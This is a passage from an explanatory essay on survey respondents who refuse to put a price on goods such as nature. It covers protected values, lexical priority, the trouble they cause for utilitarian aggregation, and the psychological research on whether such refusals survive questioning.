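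The questionnaire also included two statements meant to detect lexical priority. One was that nature conservation is always more important than raising incomes. The other was that conservation must never rely on the compulsory purchase of land, even if the owners receive compensation. To be cautious, the researchers counted only people who agreed strongly.

On this measure, 22.3% gave priority to nature and 32.8% to property rights. 5.8% gave priority to both, so about half of the respondents held at least one of the two views. Only 2.7% failed to answer the tax question, as expected if people with lexical priorities have complete rankings.

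The two groups' choices pointed in opposite directions. The researchers estimated an average willingness to pay of about 6,600 marks for people who put nature first, compared with about 550 for people who agreed strongly with neither statement. For people who put property rights first, the estimate was about 670 marks if the researchers ruled out negative values and about minus 8,000 if they allowed them. An estimate that changes so much with that assumption can't be a measure of value, and the researchers relied only on its direction. The size of the tax had no detectable effect on either group's choices, as one would expect of people who refuse to trade. But both groups were fairly small, and a formal test detected no difference between their pattern of choices and everyone else's.

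Even the nature group's high figure is far less than strict lexical priority implies, since a person who always put nature first would give up her whole income for it. Spash and Hanley suggested that people who give nature priority do so only above a threshold, after they have secured a minimum standard of living.

People who put nature first tended to be more confident about their choice than other respondents, which suggests a considered ethical view. Those who put property rights first tended to be less confident and were more likely to say that the options were hard to compare, which the researchers took as a sign of ambivalence. Some of them may have had no ranking and used a simple rule because the choice was difficult.

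Neither statement is a perfect test. A person can think that nature matters more than rising incomes without rejecting every trade between them. Compulsory purchase is a method, so someone who strongly agreed with the statement opposing it might have welcomed protection of the same forest if its owner had sold it willingly. The larger share for property rights also reflects the dispute at the time, when the environment ministry had received more than 14,000 written complaints about the plan, many about how it treated landowners. The result might have been the reverse in a dispute over an oil spill.

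Still, the survey shows that people on both sides of a dispute can refuse a trade-off, and not everyone who does so is defending the environment against money.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with value

The table sorts the reasons people gave in these surveys by the five meanings of a refusal.

| Reason for refusing | Meaning it fits |
|---|---|
| She likes the place as it is but can't put a figure on it. | No common unit |
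| She finds the options too hard to compare. | Incomparability, parity or vagueness, unless she only lacks information |
| Nature always comes before income. | Lexical priority |
| Taking money would mean approving of the loss. | Pricing is incompatible with valuing |
| Nobody may force an owner to sell. | Lexical priority if she ranks this right above all other goods; otherwise none |
| The place already belongs to the public. | None: it concerns who should pay whom |
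| It is unfair to ask her to pay. | None: it concerns how the cost is shared |
| The government should deal with it. | None: it concerns whose responsibility it is |
| She won't pay into a fund of this kind. | None: it concerns the method of payment |
| She doesn't trust politicians to keep their promises. | None: it concerns whether she would get what she paid for |

The last five reasons aren't claims about what the good is worth. A person who gives one of them might have an ordinary price and be willing to state it if the survey changed the payment method or if someone else paid. Distrust doesn't always lead to a refusal. On Rangitoto, some people gave it as a reason for contributing, because they thought the government might give in to developers unless the public fought back.

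Rights are the hardest reason to classify, because people use the word for different claims. A Finn who says that landowners have rights might rank those rights above every other good, or might only want the state to ask them before buying their land. An Aucklander who says that the public has a right to Rangitoto might mean that it could not be bought at any price, or that any developer who wants it should pay her.

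The council could make the same mistake with its ten residents. One might say that no amount would be enough because she has seen the council promise compensation before and never pay it. Asking whether she would accept $1 billion won't reveal this, since she wouldn't expect to receive that either. If the council paid her $200 up front, she might agree to give up the wood.

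## Why both respecting and discounting a refusal cause trouble for utilitarians

Suppose the council questions its ten residents again and finds that all of them mean "never". They trust the council to pay and don't mind discussing money, but they would keep the wood whatever anyone offered. Psychologists call this kind of commitment a protected value, which its holder thinks nobody should trade for any benefit, however large.

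The ten have clearly stated a preference, so the council can no longer treat them as people who rejected the question. But if the council enters their answer as they gave it, the other ninety residents' answers will have no effect on the result.

### How one refusal decides the matter

The trouble comes from combining three premises:

1. Everyone's preferences count in proportion to their strength.
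2. A person who refuses every sum has a preference of unlimited strength.
3. The best policy is the one with the greatest total.

If all three are true, a single refuser can block a policy, however many people would gain from it. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if a few people say a forest has infinite value, the average value is infinite, whatever everyone else says.

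The table shows how the council's total depends on the value it enters for the ten people who refused to name a price. The seventy supporters of the road add $7,000, and the twenty objectors who named a price subtract $3,000.

| Entry for each of the ten | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, or zero | +$4,000 | Build |
| −$150, like the other objectors | +$2,500 | Build |
| −$400 | $0 | Tie |
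| −$1,000 | −$6,000 | Don't build |
| Minus infinity, even for just one of them | Minus infinity | Don't build |

The decision changes once the council assigns each of the ten more than $400. If one entry is infinite, the other residents' answers make no difference, because adding a finite quantity to an infinite one leaves it unchanged, as Bostrom (2011) notes in *Infinite Ethics*. Even if the road were worth $1 million to each of the seventy, the total would still be minus infinity.

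Leaving the ten out also has an odd result. A resident who would accept $150 for the wood lowers the total by $150, and one who would accept $1,000 lowers it by $1,000, but one who would refuse any sum doesn't lower it at all. A resident's influence on the decision therefore grows with how much she cares about the wood, but falls to zero if she cares so much that no sum would be enough.

A utilitarian can justify ignoring some preferences. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility* (1996) that people choosing moral rules from scratch would want rules that satisfy everyone's values as well as possible, but not desires that depend on a mistake. His example is Helen, who likes avocados only because she wrongly believes they are low in calories. A friend who knows better should give her flowers instead of avocados. The council could likewise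 disregard a resident who would sell the wood if she knew that no rare owls lived there. But it can't assume that all ten have made such a mistake just because their answers are inconvenient.

### When refusals conflict

Baron and Leshner also describe a problem that arises when people refuse in opposite directions. Suppose one of the seventy supporters believes the town must never trade away emergency road access, which only the new road would provide. His entry is plus infinity, and the council has to add it to minus infinity. That sum has no answer. Since infinity plus 100 is still infinity, infinity minus infinity could be 100 as easily as zero.

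If ten people refuse to give up the wood and only one refuses to give up the road, the larger number doesn't favour the wood. Ten times minus infinity is still minus infinity, so nine of the ten add nothing to the case for the wood.

Conflicts like this may be common. The Finnish survey found refusers on both sides of the dispute over nature reserves, and the few people who gave priority to both nature and property rights could face a conflict between their own two priorities. Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, asked 76 people about five actions. 72% could not imagine any case in which a factory might acceptably dump waste in a river, and 61% said the same about failing to prosecute a business that was almost certainly discriminating against black people and women. On average, respondents considered between two and three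 of the five actions unacceptable in every case they could imagine. A government with a limited budget for inspectors and prosecutors could easily have to accept one of these actions to avoid another.

### A small chance of an infinite loss

Policies rarely have certain results, so analysts usually multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability. If losing the wood would be an infinite loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it would also count as an infinite loss, because one in a billion times infinity is infinity. The council therefore could not allow a firework display, a power line or a barbecue nearby.

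The council could not safely do nothing either, because lightning might burn the wood down. Every option would score minus infinity, so the council could not choose between them. This fails even the ten residents, because a firebreak that cut the chance of losing the wood from one in a hundred to one in a thousand would still score minus infinity. The analysis would therefore show no benefit from protecting what they care about most.

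Not every refuser thinks about risk this way. Baron and Leshner point out that people may treat very small probabilities as zero, and many of their respondents accepted small risks to things they had said they would never trade.

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in theories that give one good, or one moral rule, priority over everything else. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to deal with risk and objects to all of them:

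- **No risk is acceptable.** This rules out almost everything. A court that may never risk punishing an innocent person can't convict anybody.
- **Only certain losses matter.** The priority then almost never applies, since hardly anything is certain. Even the road's builders might go bankrupt before they felled a tree.
- **Risks are acceptable below some threshold.** This gives different answers depending on how people divide up their decisions.

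The problem with a threshold is that the decision can depend on whether risks are considered separately or together. Suppose the council accepts any risk to the wood below 1%, and a bonfire and a power line each carry a risk of 0.6%. The council could approve each of them at separate meetings. If both were on the same agenda, the council would have to reject the package because the combined risk would be about 1.2%.

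Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring sufficiently small chances would let absolute moral rules guide risky decisions. But the council would still have to decide whether to judge the bonfire and the power line separately or together.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that fixed thresholds cause trouble but argues that some absolute rules avoid it. A rule can forbid any option that is more wrongful than it needs to be, given the alternatives. Such a rule would require the council to choose the option that put the wood at the lowest risk. There would always be such an option, so the council would always have a permissible choice. However, it might have to spend its whole budget on firebreaks before it could spend anything on schools.

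### Refusers without a utility function

Writing "infinity" is a crude way to record a lexical priority. Ordinary numbers that put a resident's options in the right order would be better, but they don't always exist.

Suppose the wood could be any size from zero to ten acres, and a resident always prefers a larger wood, using money only to break ties. For any given size, she would rather have the wood and a dollar than the wood alone, so a numerical scale of her preferences must give the two options different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different sizes can't overlap, because she prefers even a slightly larger wood without the dollar to a smaller one with it. Each gap must contain at least one fraction, such as 7/3, so each size would need a fraction of its own. But there are more possible sizes than fractions, so no numerical scale can represent her preferences.

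The problem disappears if the wood comes in whole trees. The council could give her one point per tree and count any amount of money as less than one point. These scores would rank her options correctly, but they would get her attitude to risk wrong. If the council calculated her average score for each gamble, it would conclude that she would accept a small enough risk of losing a tree in return for enough money.

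*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) gives an example of a ranking that treats risk differently. Applied to the wood, it would rank gambles by the chance that the wood survives, and break ties by the chance of winning money. This ranking is complete, and it meets the usual requirement that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better. But no utility function can represent it, because probabilities vary continuously, just as acres do.

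This matters for the best-known formal argument for adding up utilities, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it. Suppose every individual and the social planner rank gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the planner also respects any preference that everyone shares, then the planner must rank policies by a sum of individual utilities.

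Ranking gambles by expected utility requires continuity, the assumption that a small enough chance of any bad outcome can be worth taking. A resident whose preferences violate it may have no utility number for the planner to add. Hammond, who reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, calls his continuity axiom "minor but necessary". It may be minor for most purposes, but it excludes the residents whose refusals cause the council's difficulty.

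A refuser with continuous preferences has a finite utility, but it can still be enormous. If she would accept no more than a one-in-a-billion risk of losing the wood for $100, the loss is about a billion times as bad for her as $100 is good. The ninety who gave figures gain a net $4,000, only forty times $100. If a dollar means about the same to everyone in the town, she would outweigh all of them and could block the road by herself, as could any resident who refused a one-in-forty risk of losing the wood for $100.

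### Distorting a view and outvoting it

If the road goes ahead, a refuser might complain either that the council didn't listen to her or that it listened but decided against her.

If the council writes −$150 next to her name, it distorts her view, because she never said that $150 would be enough. If it instead records that she would keep the wood at any price, but builds the road because other people's interests are greater, it outvotes her. Utilitarians don't object to outvoting and expect some people to lose. The twenty objectors who named a price are outvoted too when the total comes out at +$2,500.

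If the council enters a refuser's answer as infinite, simple addition makes her win. The council can defeat her only by entering something else. The best solution would record her view accurately and still let the other ninety outweigh it. Three methods attempt something like this: capping the largest values, rescaling everyone's utilities, and adding in lexical order.

### Capping the largest values

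The council could cap how much any one person's loss counts. Many surveys in effect already do this. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 120 datasets from surveys that asked each person one yes-or-no question about paying a stated amount. On average, 23% of people still said yes at or near the highest amount. The Turnbull estimator, a common way to estimate willingness to pay, treats everyone who says yes at the highest amount as willing to pay exactly that much.

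The choice of estimator makes a large difference. The Turnbull estimates averaged 332, while estimates from two methods that don't cap values at the highest amount both averaged over 1,000. These averages mix several currencies, so only the contrast between them is informative. The Turnbull estimates are lower partly because of the cap and partly because the method also rounds down everyone else's answers. Whitehead and colleagues consider the method suitable for a cautious lower limit but less suitable for estimating the typical value.

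A cap on the residents' losses would be harder to defend, because the compensation people would accept, unlike the amount they would pay, has no natural limit. With a cap of $300, the ten refusers reduce the council's total by $3,000 to +$1,000, and the road goes ahead. With a cap of $500, they reduce it by $5,000 to −$1,000, and the wood survives. Whoever sets the cap therefore decides whether the road is built. The cap also misrepresents the refusers' preferences, since it implies that $300 or $500 would make up for their loss.

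Capping reduces the reward for lying. Without a cap, an objector who would accept $150 can block the road by claiming that no amount is enough, and she loses nothing by saying so. Baron and Leshner observe that negotiators often make such false claims, though they doubt that most survey answers are posturing. With a cap of $300, one false refusal adds only $150 to the losses. But if seven of the twenty do it, the total falls from +$1,000 to −$50.

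Supporters can exaggerate too. If everyone claims the maximum, the seventy supporters add $21,000 and the thirty objectors subtract $9,000, so the calculation becomes a majority vote.

A yes-or-no vote on a compulsory tax, like the one in the Alaska survey, gives people less reason to lie. But when a refuser votes yes at the highest tax amount, the analyst must still either cap her valuation or guess it.

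### Rescaling everyone's preferences

Another approach scores each person's favourite option 1, their least favourite 0, and the others in between. The council then adds up the scores. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes this method, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens analysed in 1999 under the name relative utilitarianism.

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the usual arguments for normalizing utilities. One is fairness, because giving everybody the same scale is like giving everybody one vote. Another is that people can't take over the decision by reporting enormous numbers.

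If the only options are to build or not to build, the road gets 70 points and the wood gets 30. This doesn't distort the refusers' ranking, because the council recorded their preference for the wood even though they lost.

With rescaling, the council no longer counts anyone's preferences by strength, which favours people with little at stake. Suppose the road were worth only $1 to each of the seventy, because it would save them a few seconds a year. It would still win by 70 to 30, although twenty people would each need $150 to make up for the loss and no amount of money would compensate the other ten.

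It also makes the result depend on options that nobody intends to choose. Suppose someone adds a proposal to close the town's existing main road. This would cost each of the seventy supporters $900 and wouldn't affect the other thirty. The seventy now have a range of $1,000, from losing $900 to gaining $100, so leaving everything as it is scores 0.9 with them. The new totals are:

| Option | Seventy supporters | Thirty objectors | Total |
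|---|---|---|---|
| Build the new road | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Leave everything as it is | 63 | 30 | 93 |
| Close the main road | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The wood survives because of a proposal that came last.

The supporters could reverse this result by exaggerating. If twenty-six of them pretended that keeping things as they are would be as bad as closing the main road, the total for keeping things as they are would fall to 69.6, and the new road would win again. Rescaling prevents people from claiming enormous values, but they can still misreport how they feel about options between their best and worst.

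A refuser has a further problem when several options would spare the wood. Suppose the council could also leave the wood alone and start a bus service that she would enjoy. Compared with losing the wood, the bus service matters too little to affect her scores. The difference between keeping and losing the wood takes up her whole scale, so both options that keep it score 1 and her preference for the bus service isn't counted.

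### Adding up in lexical order

The council could instead keep more than one number for each person. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem that doesn't assume continuity. Policies still have to be ranked by a sum, but each person's utility can be a list of numbers. The council can compare the lists in lexical order, starting with the first number.

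For example, the council could use the first number for things people refuse to trade and the second for money. If it builds the road, each of the ten gets (−1, 0), each of the twenty gets (0, −150) and each of the seventy gets (0, 100). The total is (−10, 4,000). The first number is negative, so the council keeps the wood.

This method can handle opposed refusals. If the man who insists on emergency access gets (1, 0), the total becomes (−9, 3,900), which still favors the wood. In *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, Durham and Pruss suggest a related way to represent the value of persons, using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. With these numbers, ten infinite losses are worse than one.

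But the people who named a price now affect the decision only if the refusals exactly cancel out, so anyone who wants to influence it has a strong incentive to refuse. The council has also assumed that every refusal is equally strong. Nothing the residents said supports that, because each of them compared the wood or the road only with other things in their own lives.

A resident who refuses every sum has shown that the wood matters infinitely more to her than her own money, but not that it matters infinitely more than her neighbours' interests. The original argument's premise that she has a preference of unlimited strength conflates these two claims, as Aldred's distinction between an infinite valuation and an infinite loss suggests.

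The council could therefore arrange its lists differently, putting each refuser's loss of the wood in the first position, alongside the other residents' money, and the refusers' own money in the second. If it judged that losing the wood was as bad for each refuser as losing $300 would be for a neighbour, building the road would score +$1,000 in the first position, and the road would go ahead. The refusers would be outvoted even though the council had recorded their rankings exactly, since no amount of a refuser's own money could make up for her loss of the wood.

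The theorem allows either arrangement because, like Harsanyi's original, it doesn't assume any way to compare one person's gains with another's. The council would have to get the $300 figure from somewhere other than the theorem, and the refusers can't supply it.

Under the new arrangement, a refuser's money counts only when the first numbers are tied, which causes a new problem. If the council took $1,000 from her and gave her neighbour $1, the total would go up.

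## Whether refusals survive questioning

The council could avoid infinities and lexical lists if its ten residents didn't really mean "never". People often say they would never do something and then do it. If the residents would accept a price after a few minutes' thought, the council could write that price on its sheet.

Psychologists have questioned people who refuse to trade off goods to see whether they keep refusing. Most do, and those who back down often concede something other than a price.

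### Rules about actions

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that protected values come from absolute rules about what a person may do, rather than from judgments about how good or bad the results are. Someone with a rule against destroying forests objects to the felling itself, while someone who simply values forests objects to having less forest. The two usually agree, so Baron and Spranca looked for cases in which they would answer differently.

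Insensitivity to quantity is one sign of a rule, because if the act is what matters, the amount of damage may make little difference. Bartels (2007) recounts in *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* that people with a protected value for endangered species were more likely than others to say that causing one extinction is as wrong as causing five.

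Another sign is that people care especially about their own part in the matter. Lim and Baron describe a question about buying the last cheap share in a company that does something objectionable. If you don't buy it, somebody else will, and the share price won't change either way. People with a protected value tended to think the purchase wrong even though refusing would achieve nothing. Lim and Baron gave a similar questionnaire to 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and found the same pattern in each country. Neither posturing nor mere strength of feeling seemed to explain it.

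People who follow rules about actions should also mind harm they cause more than harm they allow. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, tested this with a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Some people wouldn't open it, and those with a protected value for fish species tolerated fewer downstream losses than others did. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009) reports the same link.

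However, the pattern depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates the dam story and two others like it. Half had to name the largest loss they would accept, as in the earlier studies, and those with protected values again named smaller losses. The other half considered a series of losses in turn, such as whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. In this group, the students with protected values accepted larger losses than the rest, as one would expect of people who particularly want to save fish.

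Bartels and Medin suspect that the first format makes people think about whether to act at all, while the second presents the trade as a given. They borrow a comparison from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. You might be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price, but if you decided to sell, you would hold out for the best price you could get.

Tanner and Medin (2004), in another paper called *Protected Values*, found that protected values went with a preference for acting, and that participants more often felt a duty to act than a duty to refrain. So the rule behind a refusal needn't be "do no harm", and researchers can't assume that everyone who refuses is indifferent to results.

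### Asking for an exception

Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values are hasty generalisations. A person may agree that all apples are red without stopping to think of a green one. Similarly, she may not have considered a cure for malaria when she says that nothing could justify clearing a rainforest. Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to see what happened when people stopped to think.

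In the first, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. The figure was 90% for a company dumping trash in a river, 58% for cutting down an old-growth forest and 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins. Leshner then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each action acceptable. They managed this for about half of their refusals but withdrew only 10% of them.

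The students may have lacked a way to express a more qualified view, so the second experiment offered 50 people a longer list of answers, including "unacceptable as a general rule" with exceptions. In 38% of cases, they still said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. They were also much more willing to make an exception to save a human life (30% of cases) than for economic benefits (11%).

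The third experiment combined the two methods. When people thought of an exception, they gave up the protected value 40% of the time, compared with 5% when they couldn't think of one. Yet the overall share of protected answers fell only from 57% to 54%, which could easily be chance. People relaxed some refusals but became stricter about actions nobody had challenged.

The fourth experiment gives the best evidence that the challenge itself changes minds, because some of its 63 participants had to imagine benefits for only half of the items, leaving the other half for comparison. Protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on the challenged items and went from 46% to 47% on the others. People evidently didn't apply the lesson to a new case unless someone asked them to.

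Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". "Weakly" seems too strong, since about seven in ten of the challenged refusals survived even in the fourth experiment. The experiments were also small, with 46 to 63 people in each, and more than half of every group were students.

Poliquin's survey about factory waste and discrimination also included two trade-off tasks. One offered a specific exchange, such as eliminating 100 factory jobs to prevent four extinctions, and asked whether it was acceptable. Answers to this task contradicted 17% of the protected values people had expressed earlier. The other asked people for the figure that would justify a loss, or −1 if nothing would. Answers to this task contradicted only 3% of protected values. Poliquin suggests that the −1 option reminded people of their principles. Another possible explanation is that,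 in the first task, some people who reject all trades didn't notice that they had accepted one.

The difference between 3%, 10% and 30% matters less to the council than it might seem. If three of the ten residents changed their minds, seven would still say "never", and a single "never" is enough to make a simple total infinite. The other three might also name very large figures.

### Species for species

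The kind of concession people make matters as much as how many people make one. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Leshner sorted the benefits that people imagined. An answer was "in kind" if the person would give up some of a good to save more of the same good, and "out of kind" if the person would give it up for something else, such as sacrificing species to save human lives. The table covers the 51 answers that were protected at the start.

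| Benefit the person thought of | Gave up the protected value | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 |
| More of the same good | 9 | 11 |
| A different good | 6 | 3 |
| Not specified | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 34 |

People thought of an exception in 33 of the 51 cases, but 20 of those exceptions involved giving up some of a good to save more of the same good. A person who gives species lexical priority would let two die out to save twenty, since she would always choose the option with more species. Her willingness to do so counts against an absolute rule never to cause an extinction, but an analyst can't infer from it how much money, if any, she would accept for the loss of a species.

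Only six of the 51 answers changed after the person thought of a different good, and some of those goods were human lives. The experiment may exaggerate the preference for in-kind trades, because people had just answered questions like the one about the dam. But if those questions made people think of in-kind trades, they also helped produce the fall in protected values.

The fifth experiment was about conflicts between two protected values. Fifty-two people imagined that they were the US president and had to cut government programmes, such as famine relief in Africa or the enforcement of laws against sweatshops. When both programmes in a pair were protected, people said in 66% of cases that sacrificing one for the other wouldn't be immoral. They said in only 7% of cases that both cuts would be wrong, and in 23% that such choices can always be avoided.

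This is encouraging for a government that faces opposed refusals, since it suggests that most people will accept some way of settling them. But the definition of a protected value was unusually loose, and included people who thought large enough savings could justify a cut in principle but never would in the real world. Also, choosing between famine relief and sweatshop inspections only shows how a person ranks those two programmes, not whether she would cut either to lower taxes.

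Berman and Kupor (2020) found a similar shift when people can't avoid doing harm. People refused to trade harm for benefits when they could choose to do no harm, but became much more willing to do greater harm for a greater benefit when every option involved some harm. A resident might therefore refuse to sell a single tree, yet if disease forced the council to fell part of the wood anyway, she might agree to lose a few more trees in return for a new playground. Her first answer would still have been sincere, because it was about whether to start cutting at all.

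### From a small risk to a price

A common reply to people who say that life is beyond price is that they will cross a busy street to collect some money. The reply relies on an argument that can be applied to the wood:

1. A resident accepts a one-in-10-million chance of losing the wood in return for $1.
2. If people made the same bargain 10 million times over similar woods, they would lose about one wood and receive $10 million.
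3. So the resident is implicitly willing to give up a wood for $10 million.

Someone who accepts a probability *p* of a loss in return for a sum *m* implicitly prices the loss at *m/p*. Baron and Leshner propose measuring protected values in roughly this way, an idea they credit to the economist Thomas Schelling. Analysts would ask about small risks or small amounts of harm, which people find easier to trade off, and extrapolate to larger ones.

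Baron and Leshner's sixth experiment shows that many refusers do take the first step. Forty-nine people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then.

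| Chance of harm, if the benefit is certain | Approval when the value was protected | Approval when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

The seventh experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values accepted a one-in-10-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. They became less willing as the number of occurrences rose, even though protected values are supposed to be insensitive to quantity.

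Treating tiny risks as zero can't be the whole explanation. In the wheat experiment, approval at the smallest risk fell from 43% to 13% when the benefit went from certain to a one-in-ten chance. Someone who saw no risk should have approved the wheat in both cases, since even a small chance of a benefit is better than nothing. So at least some people seem to have weighed the benefit against the harm.

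Still, weighing a small risk doesn't commit a person to a price for a loss that is certain. She may have a rule about actions. Almost everyone who drives accepts a slight chance of killing a pedestrian, but almost no one would run a pedestrian down for any amount of money. A resident can likewise allow a bonfire near the wood and refuse to have the wood felled. She would have trouble deciding how many bonfires to allow, which is the threshold problem Huemer described, but this would be a flaw in her rule, not evidence of a price.

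The calculation can also fail for someone who has no such rule. Baron and Leshner mention in passing that it doesn't hold if the value of the benefit has a maximum, as it does in Aldred's formula for well-being. The resident in his example had a well-being of 7 on $20,000 a year, and losing the wood would lower it by 4. An extra $100 would raise her well-being by about 0.01, so she should accept a risk of up to about 1 in 400 of losing the wood in exchange. The calculation therefore puts her price for the wood at 400 times $100, or $40,000. But $40,000 would raise her well-being by only 1.7, and no sum would raise it by the 4 needed to compensate her, so she has no price for the wood.

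Even when the benefit was certain and the risk was one in 10 million, people rejected the wheat in 57% of the cases where they held protected values. The order of the questions also affected the answers, so it would affect any implied price based on them. In the seventh experiment, people with protected values accepted 36% of the risks if they rated the risks first, but only 18% if they stated their values first.

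### When the question gives offence

The council can't count on a generous offer to change a refusal that questioning didn't, because such offers often go badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied why. He calls a trade-off taboo if it sets something sacred, such as a life, against something secular, such as money, and tragic if it sets two sacred things against each other.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator's decision. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. Participants were least outraged when he quickly chose to save the boy, with an average of 1.5 on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.4 when he saved the boy after long thought, and 5.7 when he thought for a long time and then chose the equipment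 and salaries. In the tragic version, where he had one liver for two dying boys, participants thought better of him for taking his time.

These results suggest that a refusal doesn't always come from a lack of thought. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* argues that sacred values are powerful because they let people avoid the hard work of weighing one thing against another. That is probably true of some refusals. But if hesitating over a price is shameful, a person who has thought carefully about the wood will answer just as fast as one who never has.

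People differ in which trades they find offensive. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of campus political groups about buying and selling body parts, votes and the right to adopt orphans. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. The hospital's $1 million, for instance, might pay for nurses who would save other children.

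Answering people's objections has a more limited effect. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* summarises a survey in which about 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoptions, mostly because they feared that the rich would buy and the desperate would sell. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a generous minimum income and that every other method had failed. About 60% still opposed the markets.

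In most of this research, little was at stake for anyone. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that people must become less deferential to sacred values as the stakes rise, because nobody can fund every sacred cause without limit. This is surely right about budgets, but evidence from a violent conflict suggests that higher stakes don't always make people more willing to accept payment.

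*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Respondents considered hypothetical peace deals that required a painful concession. Everyone opposed the concessions, but 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and over 80% of the refugees also said that no benefit to their people could justify them.

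Each person saw one of three deals, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic deal required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A second version added $1,000 a year for ten years for every Palestinian family. A third added a declaration that Israel was giving up what it believed to be its sacred right to the West Bank.

The money made the deal more acceptable to students who only had a strong preference, but those who held the issue sacred became angrier and expected more support for violence against the deal. The same happened among settlers when the deal offered $1 billion a year from the United States, or peace. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect. Among settlers with sacred values, it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by about three quarters. People didn't think the gesture made the deal more likely to work, so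 it seems to have mattered to them for its own sake.

In a piece published by Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the team, says that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The people in these studies were answering questions, not voting on a treaty, and those with sacred values may have differed from the others in other ways too. For example, they may have trusted the other side less and seen the money as a bribe. Ginges and colleagues don't think the values are infinite, since people can trade one sacred value for another.

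Even so, the backlash is hard to explain if refusers have a hidden price. If a refuser were only holding out for more, a better offer should bring her closer to agreement. But if a council raised its offer for the wood from $150 to $1,000, some of its ten residents might go from voting against the road to chaining themselves to the trees.

### Before the challenge or after it

Suppose one of the ten changes her answer. Baron and Leshner would give the new answer more weight, because they think of values as judgements that people endorse on reflection. On this view, a person forms a value much as she forms a concept, and can do it well or badly. They describe the questioning as a kind of "cognitive therapy".

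They have a good case when the resident corrects herself. She might say "never", then change her answer when she remembers that her neighbour's son nearly died because the ambulance had to go round the wood. She would be changing it because she had overlooked something she cares about, not because anyone told her what to think.

But the challenges in these experiments all pushed people toward accepting trades. Researchers asked people to imagine benefits great enough to justify a loss. They didn't ask people who were willing to trade to imagine losing something that no benefit could replace. The first experiment's interviewer also told people that some of their answers might not really be protected values, which strongly hinted at the expected reply. To learn which views survive reflection, researchers would have to challenge the $150 answers as hard as the refusals.

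The $150 answers might not survive questioning. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviews many studies in which the prices people gave barely depended on what they were buying. In one, people would pay on average only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced their risk of injury by three times as much. In another, people would pay little or nothing more to protect three wilderness areas than to protect one. If a refusal doesn't count because it is insensitive to quantity or changes with the question, many prices shouldn't count either. Refusals may even be steadier than prices in some respects. Tanner and Medin found that rewording a choice swayed people with few protected values but not people with strong ones.

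When people who refuse a trade are challenged and then name a figure, that figure may also be a poor measure of what they stand to lose. Some of Poliquin's participants named a sum for something they had said they would never trade. When the questions covered a wider range of harm, other people's sums spread out, but theirs hardly changed.

So the council should look at what has changed in a resident's answer. If she now says she would give up the wood to save a larger forest across the valley, that answer is more accurate than "never" and should replace it, though it still doesn't give the council a dollar value. If she names a sum herself and stands by it the following week, the council can use it. A sum the council has worked out from her attitude to bonfires is different, because Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would accept such extrapolations. The council could show her the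 figure and ask whether she would take it, and if she says no, it isn't her price.

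## Whether a refusal is a preference or a moral judgement

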